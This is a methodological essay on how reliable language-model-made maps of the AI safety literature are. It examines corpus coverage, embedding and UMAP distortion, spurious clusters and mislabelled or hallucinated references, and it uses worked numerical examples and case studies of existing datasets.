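# How reliable are maps of the AI safety literature made with language models?

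## How language models are used to map a literature, and where errors enter

A literature map arranges the texts of a research field into named groups. It is often a picture in which each dot stands for one text, accompanied by summaries of the groups and links to the texts. Bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, have made such maps from citation records for decades. Since 2022, several people working on AI safety have used language models (programs that process and generate text) to help make maps from the words of the texts. A language model can convert each text into numbers so that texts can be compared, name the resulting groups, and write the summaries.

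AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, is a natural subject for this kind of mapping because its literature is scattered. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues gathered work on alignment, the part of the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Their collection, the Alignment Research Dataset, held 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, but only 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with blogs, newsletters, wikis and transcripts of talks. They thought that researchers had gained speed by working this way, but had made the field hard for newcomers to navigate. The literature was still scattered when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). They found no peer-reviewed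 conference devoted to AI safety alone, and had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. In the forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader who came to the field in 2026 describes finding no good way to search for papers on a given technique, and having Anthropic's language model Claude read and tag several thousand papers.

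### The stages of a map

Every map starts from a corpus, the set of texts to arrange. A mapmaker can build one by searching a database, or by starting with a small seed set of papers and adding others through citations. The Claude project began with about 350 papers, collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the about 3,000 that Claude confidently classified as AI safety. The quality of such a selection can be measured by recall, the share of all relevant texts that the corpus includes, and precision, the share of texts in the corpus that are relevant.

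Next, a trained model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts the model treats as similar get nearby lists. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists when each is drawn as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the arrows' lengths.

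Suppose a model gave text A the embedding (3, 4), text B (4, 3) and text C (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine for A and B is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the two texts count as close. For A and C it is (3×4 + 4×(−3))/(5×5) = 0. A text at (6, 8) would have a cosine of exactly 1 with A, since only direction matters. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the individual numbers seldom have a meaning anyone could name.

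Embeddings with hundreds of numbers per text are impossible to draw and awkward to cluster, so most mapmakers use a projection to reduce each embedding to a few numbers, or to two for a picture. A common method, UMAP, finds the nearest neighbours of each text and then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps those neighbours together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the texts into groups. With k-means, the analyst picks a number *k* and the algorithm puts every text into one of *k* groups. HDBSCAN, which is also popular, finds crowded regions separated by sparser ones and can leave stray texts ungrouped. Some mapmakers cluster papers by their citations instead of their text, for instance with bibliographic coupling, which links two papers that cite the same earlier works.

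A cluster is initially just a list of texts. A person or a language model has to read some of them and write a label, then a summary. Careful mapmakers use grounding, which means they restrict the model's statements to supplied texts so that a reader can check each statement against its source. Finally, they publish the map with links to the individual texts.

### One complete chain

*Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment* (Mensikova, Rizzo and Hinkelman, 2026) is a recent example that reports nearly all its settings. It maps the use of AI in life cycle assessment, which is the accounting of a product's environmental burden from raw material to disposal. The paper is not about AI safety, but its method applies there too, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also clustered sentence embeddings in the exploratory part of their study.

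The team found 1,509 records in Scopus, a bibliographic database. They kept 538 after reading titles and abstracts, rejecting, for example, papers that used "LCA" for latent class analysis. They were able to download the full texts of 209. They embedded the abstracts of these 209 papers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose model that represents each text as 384 numbers, and used UMAP to reduce these to 10. They then grouped the papers with HDBSCAN, using a minimum cluster size of 15, and got eight clusters.

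For each cluster, the team gave Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the 15 abstracts that HDBSCAN ranked as the strongest members. They asked it for three lines: a title, a short description, and an account of how the papers use AI. In a separate pass, small language models read the first 12,000 characters of each paper's full text and filled in seven fields, such as the assessment stage and the AI technique. The published map gives two representative papers for each cluster.

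The clusters were checked with what the paper calls a "quick manual skim", and the machine-written titles were compared with each cluster's most distinctive words. That comparison can show that a title suits its cluster, but not that eight is a sensible number of clusters or that a specialist would choose the same ones. The paper's conclusion that its analyses confirm the method's "robustness" therefore seems too strong.

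### What can go wrong at each stage

At the corpus stage, errors come from missing texts. The life cycle map left out 329 of its 538 relevant papers (61%) because the team could not get the full text, and 137 of the remaining 209 came through one publisher, Elsevier. The team ran some analyses on both sets to check that the smaller resembled the larger. But the clustering used only abstracts, which the team had for all 538 papers, so it could have included them all. In AI safety, the texts most likely to be missed are those outside the citation network. The Claude database underrepresents blog posts and leans towards the papers it started from, as its author acknowledges.

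Embedding and projection can both distort the distances between papers. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten embedding models on the same 500,000 publications from 26 disciplines. The models produced similar broad arrangements of the disciplines. Within a discipline and five-year period, though, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper. One of the ten was the MiniLM model used for the life cycle map. At its standard setting, it drops everything after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which truncated nearly half of the combined titles and abstracts in the comparison. Projection adds further distortion because four texts can all be equally similar to one another in an embedding, but a flat map cannot place four points at equal distances from one another. Mensikova and colleagues warn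 that the wide gap between one cluster and the rest of their map has no reliable meaning.

Clustering can produce spurious structure, meaning groups or boundaries that come from the method or the corpus rather than the field. K-means returns five groups when the analyst asks for five, whatever the texts are like. Kirchner and colleagues settled on five for alignment research and granted that the choice had "a subjective component". HDBSCAN uses a minimum cluster size, which is 15 in the life cycle map, so a real topic with twelve papers cannot form its own cluster there.

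Labels can also mislead. Llama-3 titled one of the eight clusters "Life Cycle Assessment of Water Treatment Technologies", yet the two papers listed as its best representatives deal with marine invasions and ecotoxicology. The title has some basis, since "wastewater treatment" was among the cluster's distinctive phrases, but someone looking for ecotoxicology would miss it. The same paper's text discusses a cluster named "Integrating AI and LCA for Sustainable Agriculture and Energy Systems", but no such title appears in its tables. The name appears to join the first half of one listed title to the second half of another, which may be a leftover from an earlier run or an editing mistake. The authors present the cluster as an interesting result, but acknowledge that the labelling procedure may have influenced its name.

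Unfaithful summaries assert things that the texts do not support, and more steps between text and summary create more opportunities for such errors. In *Real Deep Research for AI, Robotics and Beyond* (2025), the pipeline draws 50 random papers from each cluster, has a model reduce them to three keywords, and then has OpenAI's o3 model write a survey of the field guided by the keywords. According to the paper, the clusters should keep the survey grounded in the actual structure of the research, but they can do so only if they match that structure.

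Finally, the published map can contain false references. A language model may hallucinate a citation, which means that it cites a work that does not exist or invents key details of a real one. This happened in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a large annual survey that people wrote with language models in supporting roles. A commenter whose group's work appeared in the survey reported that three entries had correct links but titles that matched no real paper or post, and that the link for a listed critique led to a placeholder address. The survey's makers say in *Methodology* that they gave their models only one simple task at a time and reviewed the output closely.

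### Why errors travel

Each stage works only with what the previous stage passed on. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) point out in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* that the search query therefore affects every later stage, since it determines which papers are retrieved. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) took this as a reason to inspect the corpus before any writing began in *PARIS*, a system of language-model agents that carries out a literature review from search to draft. In a trial review on chatbots and student learning, the inspection led to corrections that raised the number of pre-2023 studies from 1 to 19. A summary of the first corpus could have been faithful to every paper in it and still have left out nearly all the earlier work.

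Losses compound across the stages of making a map. For example, if the corpus contains 80% of the relevant texts, the clustering places 80% of those properly, and the descriptions are right for 80% of what remains, then only about 51% of the relevant texts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) end up present, well placed and well described, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a short forum post on an unusual subject seems more likely than a standard paper to go wrong at each stage. That would raise the total above 51% but concentrate the errors in one kind of work.

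The early errors are also the hardest to see. A reader can find a dead link by clicking on it, but nothing on the map shows that a paper is missing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) says such omissions spread unnoticed from the literature review into the ideas and writing that follow. Errors are also difficult to correct. According to *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (2025), correcting the finished text happens after errors have built up over several stages, while correcting within each stage neglects the context that runs across them.

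### Three uses and what each requires

How much these errors matter depends on what the map is for and on whether they affect its reliability or its validity, which are easy to confuse. A procedure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if that result matches the field.

Mensikova and colleagues fixed the random state of UMAP, the starting point for its random choices, so that repeating the computation would give the same result. Such repeatability is only weak evidence that a map is reliable. A stronger test changes the random state, the embedding model or the sample of papers and measures how far the groupings agree, for instance with the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groupings, about 0 for chance agreement). A map that passes may still be wrong because, as Treny Ortega notes, models can share an error. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) found that in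 topic models, which infer themes from word counts, a theme's top words can stay the same from run to run while its full word probabilities differ. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), on social measures built from embeddings, treats stability as a prerequisite for validity, which must be argued from several kinds of evidence, including agreement with an independent measure.

Finding papers is the least demanding use. The reader opens what the map turns up, so a wrong inclusion wastes only a minute, and the clusters need not correspond to anything real. Two embedding models that share eight of 25 neighbours may both serve this reader well, provided the other 17 from each are relevant too. Recall matters most, because the reader can't open a paper that the map doesn't turn up. The Claude database's author found it helpful for tracking down papers and datasets, which is believable even with its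 acknowledged gaps.

A map must meet a much higher standard if readers use it to learn how a field is divided. Its boundaries should stay much the same when a different model is used, and people in the field should recognise them. Newcomers are badly placed to notice a false boundary because they don't yet know the field's divisions. Kirchner and colleagues pointed out that alignment research had no universally accepted division into subfields, so there is no standard to check a map against. The *Shallow review*, which was meant to help new researchers orient themselves, reports that automated clustering "wasn't very good", but gives no details or test results to support this. Its tree of research agendas was drawn up by hand and lets people and works appear in more than one place. For a quick check, 50 technical researchers were asked to look at the parts they knew.

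The third use is counting work to set priorities. ETO's *Documentation* presents the Map of Science as a tool for tracking research output and growth. The map sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters by citations and text similarity. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* was made by hand in the hope that people would use it to spot bottlenecks and missing pieces. Counts need valid group boundaries and roughly equal recall in every group, because a group may look small only because the corpus is missing more of its papers. The *Shallow review* cautions that the absence of a paper or researcher from its list is not strong evidence about relevance.

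Suppose two topics have 100 works each, but researchers on the first post preprints while researchers on the second write on forums. If the corpus includes 90 works on the first topic and 30 on the second, the map will show the second with a third as much work, and a funder might try to fill a gap that does not exist. Running the same pipeline on the same sources again would produce the same counts.

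## Collections of alignment writing: what they contain and what they miss

The Alignment Research Dataset, which Kirchner and colleagues published in 2022, shows a false trend in AI alignment research because the way they gathered texts led to uneven recall.

### What the Alignment Research Dataset contains

Kirchner and colleagues collected some texts in bulk and picked others one at a time. They downloaded every Alignment Forum post except meetup announcements. They also took 1,326 articles from 14 blogs and websites they considered relevant, and report excluding nothing from those sites. More than a third of these articles (479) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, and 278 came from Qualia Computing, a blog mainly about consciousness. The collection also includes 23 books, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and articles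 published outside arXiv, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 582 wiki entries.

They were much more selective about arXiv papers. They started from an existing bibliography, added papers from two others, from a newsletter and from their own reading, and removed any that were not about alignment, which left 707. With the forum posts, the collection came to 6,062 items. The number of distinct works is smaller, because a newsletter summary and the paper it summarises count as two items.

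The dataset takes in whole blogs, including irrelevant articles, but its arXiv papers were picked one by one, which leaves out some relevant ones. Differences between the blogs and the papers may therefore reflect how they were selected as well as the kind of writing. Kirchner and colleagues used only the forum posts and arXiv papers for their five clusters. They thought leaving out the other sources was unlikely to cause a strong bias, because many blog posts and reports also appear on the Alignment Forum or are announced there.

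Volunteers soon took over the dataset. *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a developer's notes from that September, describes how a group of software engineers set out to make the dataset searchable. They had worked on Stampy, a question-and-answer project about AI safety now found at AISafety.info. The volunteers also changed the dataset's contents. The original release included more than 28,000 posts from LessWrong, a broader forum, as a baseline for comparison. The later version has only selected LessWrong posts, adds selected posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, and no longer lists Qualia Computing among its blogs.

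According to its description page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the public copy has 14,271 items, and the LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". In a file listing for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the three forums take up about 165 of 440 megabytes and arXiv papers take up 117. A map that weighted texts by length would therefore lean towards forum writing.

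This copy, hosted on Hugging Face, is listed there as last updated on 16 November 2023. In a 2026 forum thread, one of the maintainers confirmed that it was out of date and recommended using the collecting software instead, but that software did not yet gather comments.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model counted 2,328 safety papers, 2,113 of them (91%) from 2024 or later. Some of these were already available as preprints in November 2023, but a map made from the Hugging Face copy would leave out most of them.

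### A decline that did not happen

Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that the drop came from how they had collected the papers. Their starting bibliography dated from 2020, and they had added newer papers conservatively to limit the number of irrelevant ones.

That bibliography already contained a puzzling drop. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its makers found fewer technical papers for 2020 than for 2019, but the size of the drop, and even its direction, depended on what they counted:

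| Technical safety works counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog posts and other web texts added | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Delay was one likely cause. Riedel and Deibel found many papers through review articles, which list only existing work, and through organisations, which may not yet know what their own researchers have just published. A list made this way tends to be thinnest for its most recent year. But they cautioned that delay could not explain why work on governance and forecasting had not fallen too. They also considered the pandemic and a shift from papers to blog posts, and did not settle on an explanation.

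Kirchner and colleagues had better grounds for calling the decline in their own data spurious, since it continued through years that the original bibliography did not cover. The later conference count also supports them, with 9 safety papers for 2019, 26 for 2020, 31 for 2021 and 48 for 2022. The numbers are small and conferences are only part of the field, but the count did not start from an existing bibliography.

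### Repairing the count with a classifier

Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to find the missing papers. Its examples of alignment research were their 707 arXiv papers, and its counterexamples were 1,679 other arXiv papers that those 707 cited. The SPECTER model turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights so that alignment papers tend to get high scores and the counterexamples low ones. The team trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

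On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen counterexample. Guessing would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Kirchner and colleagues call an AUC of 0.75 good performance, but the classifier scored the counterexample higher in one pair out of four.

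We can't work out from the AUC how many papers a filter will miss, because that depends on the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 0.75 accepts only the paper that scored 0.9, so precision is 100% but recall is 50%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 accepts both alignment papers but also the non-alignment paper that scored 0.7, so recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 67%. Kirchner and colleagues chose 0.75 after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and skimming papers. They did not publish precision or recall at that cutoff.

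They then scored all the papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 that scored high enough, six and a half times the number they had chosen by hand. With these papers included, the number of arXiv papers grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

The decline was probably an error, but I would not conclude from this that the new curve has the right slope.

 

Alignment research made up 30% of the papers in the training data but surely a much smaller share of the whole arXiv section, and precision falls when relevant papers are rarer. For example, suppose a filter accepts 40% of alignment papers and 10% of all others. If 300 of 1,000 papers are about alignment, it accepts 120 relevant papers and 70 irrelevant ones, a precision of 63%. If only 50 are about alignment, it accepts 20 relevant papers and 95 irrelevant ones, and precision drops to 17%.

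The real filter probably did better than that, because most papers in the section scored close to 0 and were easier to reject than works that alignment researchers cite. But the section was growing, so a filter that wrongly accepted even a small, constant share of its papers would accept more of them every year, and the count would rise even if alignment research did not grow.

The counterexamples were also imperfect. They were papers that alignment researchers had cited but that were not on the list, and some were presumably alignment papers that the list had missed. Training on those papers pushed the classifier toward the wrong answer. The test papers were labeled the same way, so the measured AUC would be misleading too.

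A more basic risk is that the filter finds only work resembling the seed set. A relevant paper can have an embedding far from those of the 707 seed papers if it addresses a new problem or uses another discipline's vocabulary. SPECTER's training used citations, so it may also place work from a separate citation community farther away than the content warrants.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the classifier in two more ways. It rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which was an easy test. It also accepted Alignment Forum posts, which was more informative because the training data contained no posts, but many of those posts discuss the same topics as the seed papers. A harder test would have used alignment papers that the bibliographers had overlooked, since the filter was meant to find those.

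### How a seed set shapes a collection

Riedel and Deibel aimed for nearly complete coverage only of formal research published since 2016 by 17 organisations with a safety focus, which came to about 360 items. They focused on organisations because they could email them and ask for their papers, while work by unaffiliated researchers was much harder to find.

A researcher who commented on the database pointed out that it included AugMix, a paper with co-authors from Google DeepMind, but not another robustness paper by the same first author from the same year, which had about four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. One of the database's makers agreed that it was biased towards safety organisations and said they had no easy way to track individuals. He added the missing paper but expected a later review to remove it for being too concerned with near-term problems.

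A seed set built around organisations would miss more today. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. For 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text were, so a search through those organisations and funders would miss about 84%. The project estimates that it overlooked around 10% of affiliations, and it probably defines safety more broadly than Riedel and Deibel did, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

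Citations can lead to people outside the organisations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, posted under the name Corm, used citations to extend a seed set that Claude had found directly or through existing lists. The database now has close to 4,000 entries, and readers can submit more.

Corm's rule that a paper must cite at least three seeds keeps out papers that mention AI safety in passing, but it is also more likely to exclude relevant papers on unusual topics. For example, a paper on a popular topic and an equally relevant paper on an obscure topic might each cite ten works on AI safety. If each of those citations has a 50% chance of being to a seed in the first paper and a 20% chance in the second, the first has a 95% chance of citing at least three seeds and the second has a 32% chance. (Both figures assume that the citations are independent.)

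The method can also distort trends over time. Corm was certain that papers were missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. This is probably because searching for papers that cite the seeds tends to find ones published later. A collection with too few early papers would exaggerate growth. The 2022 dataset had too few recent papers and showed a false decline instead.

Readers soon found other gaps. The database had no articles from Distill, an online machine-learning journal, while the 2022 dataset had 49. It also lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, a site where an Anthropic team publishes research on the inner workings of language models. A former member of that team said the arXiv versions of some of the site's papers had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web pages. If a seed paper is one of these, a search for works citing its arXiv version will find almost nothing.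 Corm's original search had also found only a couple of forum posts, and he began using the Alignment Research Dataset's software to add more.

Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and the computing power it required. Corm advised readers not to "put too much stock" in these scores. That seems wise, at least for novelty, because a model can't judge whether a paper's idea is new without comparing it with earlier work, including work the collection may have missed.

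### Estimating coverage from two lists

Readers' complaints can show that a list is missing papers, but not how many. Comparing it with a second list can give an estimate. Suppose list A has 350 papers, list B has 200, and 140 papers are on both. If B is a fair sample of the field, A should contain about the same share of the field as it does of B, which is 140/200, or 70%. The field would then have about 350/0.7 = 500 papers.

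The estimated total is N = (a × b)/m, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of papers they share. Here, N = (350 × 200)/140 = 500. The two lists together contain 350 + 200 − 140 = 410 different papers, so an estimated 90 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many in a second catch already have marks.

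The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on A doesn't make a paper more likely to be on B. Lists that share sources break this assumption. Suppose the field has 600 papers, 400 in well-known bibliographies and 200 outside them. List A includes 300 of the well-known papers and 50 of the others, and list B includes 180 and 20. If the choices are independent within each group, the lists will share 135 well-known papers (75% of 180) and 5 others (25% of 20), again 140 in total. The formula still gives a total of 500 papers and coverage of 70%, but A covers only 350 of the 600, or 58%.

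The error can be much larger if neither list includes forum posts, because the formula then estimates only the number of papers the lists could have included. The estimate stays the same however many relevant posts researchers have written.

Existing collections of alignment research share many sources. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's database, which drew on earlier reviews and bibliographies. Corm asked Claude for existing lists of AI safety papers and later used the Alignment Research Dataset to help with forum posts. A large overlap between these collections would therefore be weak evidence that either is complete.

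Matching errors, by contrast, can make coverage look worse than it is. If a paper's title changes between preprint and conference, a program may fail to recognise the two versions as the same work and so undercount the overlap. The conference project found 45 ICML papers whose titles had changed significantly between versions.

Someone who knows a subfield well can supply the second list from memory. One reader did this for *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The reader, who knew the work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks compute their outputs), reported that the data missed about half of what Google DeepMind had produced on the topic in the period. This estimate is weak evidence about coverage of other companies and topics.

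One of the survey's makers explained that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He decided not to add them because that would have treated companies inconsistently. That was reasonable for a survey that compares companies. Adding only the missing papers that readers complain about improves recall in the subfields with the most attentive readers, and can make the counts less comparable. The same applies to Corm's invitation to submit missing papers.

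Lists can show the same apparent gap because they leave out the same sources. The IAPS survey found no papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to evade oversight, and the conference project found only nine among its 2,328 papers. Neither was designed to cover forum posts in general, so the shared gap is poor evidence that few people work on control.

### Screening without a seed set

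The conference project avoids seed bias by starting with a complete list of the 55,794 papers accepted at the three conferences over the period. DeepSeek sorted each paper into one of four classes, including AI safety, based on its title and abstract. The selection did not use citations or authors' employers. Within the three conferences, the project can miss a safety paper only by misclassifying it. It still leaves out workshop papers, rejected papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its makers acknowledge are a large part of safety research.

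The project published the classifier's instructions and its reasoning for each paper, so readers can assess precision by checking whether the 2,328 selected papers belong. Measuring recall requires looking through the papers the model rejected. The project's post gives no recall figure, and Corm's post gives none for Claude's screening. Claude kept only papers it was confident about, so most of the relevant papers it missed were probably borderline.

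Checking the rejected papers takes a lot of work because there are so many of them. DeepSeek rejected 53,466 papers. If just 1% of these were about safety, it missed about 535. Even if all 2,328 papers it selected were about safety, its recall would be 2,328/(2,328 + 535), or about 81%.

A researcher who checks 300 randomly chosen rejections and finds no safety papers still cannot rule out a recall of 81% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true share of safety papers among the rejections is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, the share at which recall would be 81%. To show that recall is at least 95%, the researcher would need to check about 1,300 rejections and find no safety papers.

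In medicine, researchers can test a screening model on a completed systematic review by counting how many of the included studies the model would have kept. Such a review usually has a narrow question and written inclusion criteria. High recall there may not carry over to AI safety, where specialists disagree about what belongs.

The comments on Riedel and Deibel's database show how strongly people can disagree about this. The makers left out papers that would probably have been written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. The researcher who had raised the missing robustness paper objected that this rule was unreasonable for work on verification, which aims to prove that a neural network will behave as required. He argued that two early papers had opened up the subject and that their popularity with other academics should not count against them. The maker who replied said he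 would rather drop most of the similar DeepMind papers too, and admitted that as a layman he could not tell from the abstracts which papers were notable. A model that included all the verification papers would have high recall by the researcher's standard but low precision by the maker's.

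## Mathematics and simulation: when clusters are real and when the method makes them

Some clustering algorithms will divide any data into groups, as an example with twelve numbers can demonstrate. A map of AI safety texts could therefore show groups that don't exist, even if everyone agreed on which texts belong to the field.

### Groups from evenly spread points

K-means tries to keep every text close to the centre of its group, which is the average of the embeddings in it. The quantity it tries to make small is

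J = Σ ‖x − μ‖²

where *x* is a text's embedding, *μ* is the centre of that text's group, and the sum runs over all texts. The algorithm starts with one provisional centre, often picked at random, for each of the *k* groups that the analyst wants. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats both steps until no text changes groups. Neither step can increase J, so the procedure always comes to a stop.

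K-means can also be run on the whole numbers from 1 to 12 in place of the texts. These numbers are evenly spaced, and the algorithm is again set to find three groups. If the provisional centres are 2, 7 and 10, the groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. The centres move to 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5, no number changes groups, and J is 15. If the centres start at 2, 3 and 12 instead, the algorithm stops at 1–3, 4–7 and 8–12, with a J of 17. K-means returns three groups from both starts, although the numbers have no natural boundary after 3 or after 4.

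Most software runs k-means from several starting points and keeps the result with the lowest J. That would probably give the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 every time, but this repeatability doesn't show that the groups are real. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, points out that getting exactly *k* clusters gives "a (false) suggestion of success". He advises analysts to ask whether k-means suits their problem before they look for the best *k*.

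### The elbow plot and the silhouette score

An elbow plot shows J for a range of values of *k*. J tends to fall as *k* rises and reaches zero when every text is its own group, so the analyst looks for a bend in the curve, after which more groups lower J only slightly. Sometimes there is no such bend. *Structure of 311 Service Requests as a Signature of Urban Location* (2016), which used k-means on residents' requests to city governments, found a clear bend at four clusters for New York but no obvious number for Boston.

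A clear bend doesn't prove much either. These are the lowest possible values of J for the numbers 1 to 12, with the silhouette score of the same groupings:

| Number of groups | J | Mean silhouette |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 143 | undefined |
| 2 | 35 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.38 |

J drops by 108 when *k* goes from 1 to 2, then by 20, then by 7. An analyst would see an elbow at two groups, or perhaps three. The curve bends because J for evenly spread points on a line shrinks roughly as 1/*k*². In *d* dimensions it shrinks roughly as 1/*k*^(2/*d*), so with ten dimensions, doubling *k* lowers J by only about 13% and the curve looks much flatter. The shape of the plot therefore depends on the number of dimensions as well as on any groups in the data. Schubert wants researchers to stop using the elbow method and reviewers to reject conclusions drawn from it.

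A text's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other texts in its group and *b* is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean compact, well-separated groups. If the numbers 1 to 12 are split into the groups 1–6 and 7–12, the number 3 has *a* = 1.8 and *b* = 6.5, so its score is 4.7/6.5 = 0.72. The number 6, at the edge of its group, scores only 0.14. The average over all twelve numbers is 0.57.

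Neither that respectable average nor the top score for two groups rules out the possibility that there are no separate groups. The silhouette has no value for a single group, because there is then no other group to measure *b* against, so it can only compare divisions into two or more groups. It also favours compact clusters, so it can give a low score to a real topic that stretches gradually from theory to applications.

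### Methods that choose the number of groups themselves

HDBSCAN avoids some of this because it looks for crowded regions. It first measures how crowded each text's surroundings are, using the distance to a neighbour of fixed rank, such as the fifth nearest. It then links the texts, treating any two as no closer than the larger of their two neighbour distances, which makes it harder for a few stray texts to bridge separate groups. Finally, it gradually lowers the maximum link length, which breaks the corpus into pieces. It discards pieces below the minimum cluster size as stray texts and, among the rest, favours those that hold together over a wide range of maximum lengths.

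In the numbers from 1 to 12, the links in the middle of the line all drop out at the same length. The line doesn't form two separate groups over any range of lengths, so HDBSCAN has no basis for dividing it. Real texts are never spaced this evenly, though. Even random scatter has some dense patches, and with a small minimum cluster size HDBSCAN can report them as clusters. Leaving texts out can also distort counts of work by topic, since a topic whose texts are spread thinly may lose most of them.

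When mapmakers cluster papers by citations, they usually treat the papers as a network and use community detection, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common measure of success is modularity:

Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²]

where the sum runs over the groups, *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number inside a group, and *D* is the number of link ends attached to the group's papers. The term (D/2m)² is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance, given how many links its papers have. The widely used Louvain algorithm starts with every paper on its own, moves papers between groups as long as Q rises, then merges the groups and repeats.

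If six papers form two triangles joined by one link, there are seven links, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven link ends. Dividing the papers into the two triangles gives a modularity, Q, of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. If twelve papers form a ring, each linked only to the papers on either side of it, there is no natural break, but cutting the ring into three groups of four gives a Q of 3 × (3/12 − (8/24)²) = 0.42. The arbitrary groups have a higher modularity than the real triangles, so even a fairly high modularity is not enough to show that communities exist.

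The analyst can also influence the number of communities. One version of Louvain has a resolution setting, and raising it produces more and smaller groups. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez adjusted this setting for each of 100 literatures until the number of clusters matched the number in a published review. That was reasonable for their purpose of comparing descriptions, but it means that the number of clusters in their experiment is not evidence about the literature.

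### What a UMAP picture keeps

UMAP concentrates on the nearest neighbours of each text. It gives the link from a text to each of its neighbours a weight of

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

where *d* is the distance to the neighbour, *ρ* is the distance to the closest neighbour, and *σ* is a scale. UMAP sets *σ* separately for every text so that the text's weights add up to the base-2 logarithm of the number of neighbours.

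The separate scale removes information about how tightly packed a group is. Suppose UMAP uses three neighbours, so the weights must add up to log₂3, or about 1.58. A text in a tight group has neighbours at distances of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, while a text in a loose group has them at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17 in both cases, because *σ* is five times as large for the text in the loose group. A small, dense cluster on the map is therefore not necessarily a more unified topic than a large, sparse one.

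UMAP then looks for positions in the picture that fit the weights. It pulls linked texts together and pushes others apart, but the push weakens quickly with distance. In a simplified version, the penalty for placing two unlinked texts a distance *D* apart is ln(1 + 1/*D*²), which is 0.69 at a distance of 1, 0.04 at 5 and 0.0004 at 50. Because the penalty is almost the same at 5 as at 50, the width of the gap between two islands depends heavily on where UMAP started and when it stopped. The original distance between two texts that are not neighbours hardly enters the calculation.

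Most published tests of these distortions come from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells and use UMAP, or an older method called t-SNE, to draw the cells on a plane. Each cell is represented by a long list of numbers, much like an embedding. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared the 30 nearest neighbours of each cell before and after projection, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 when two sets of neighbours are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours stayed the same. The projections also preserved the relations between whole groups poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings in the pictures had a correlation of 0.4 or less with those in the original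 data.

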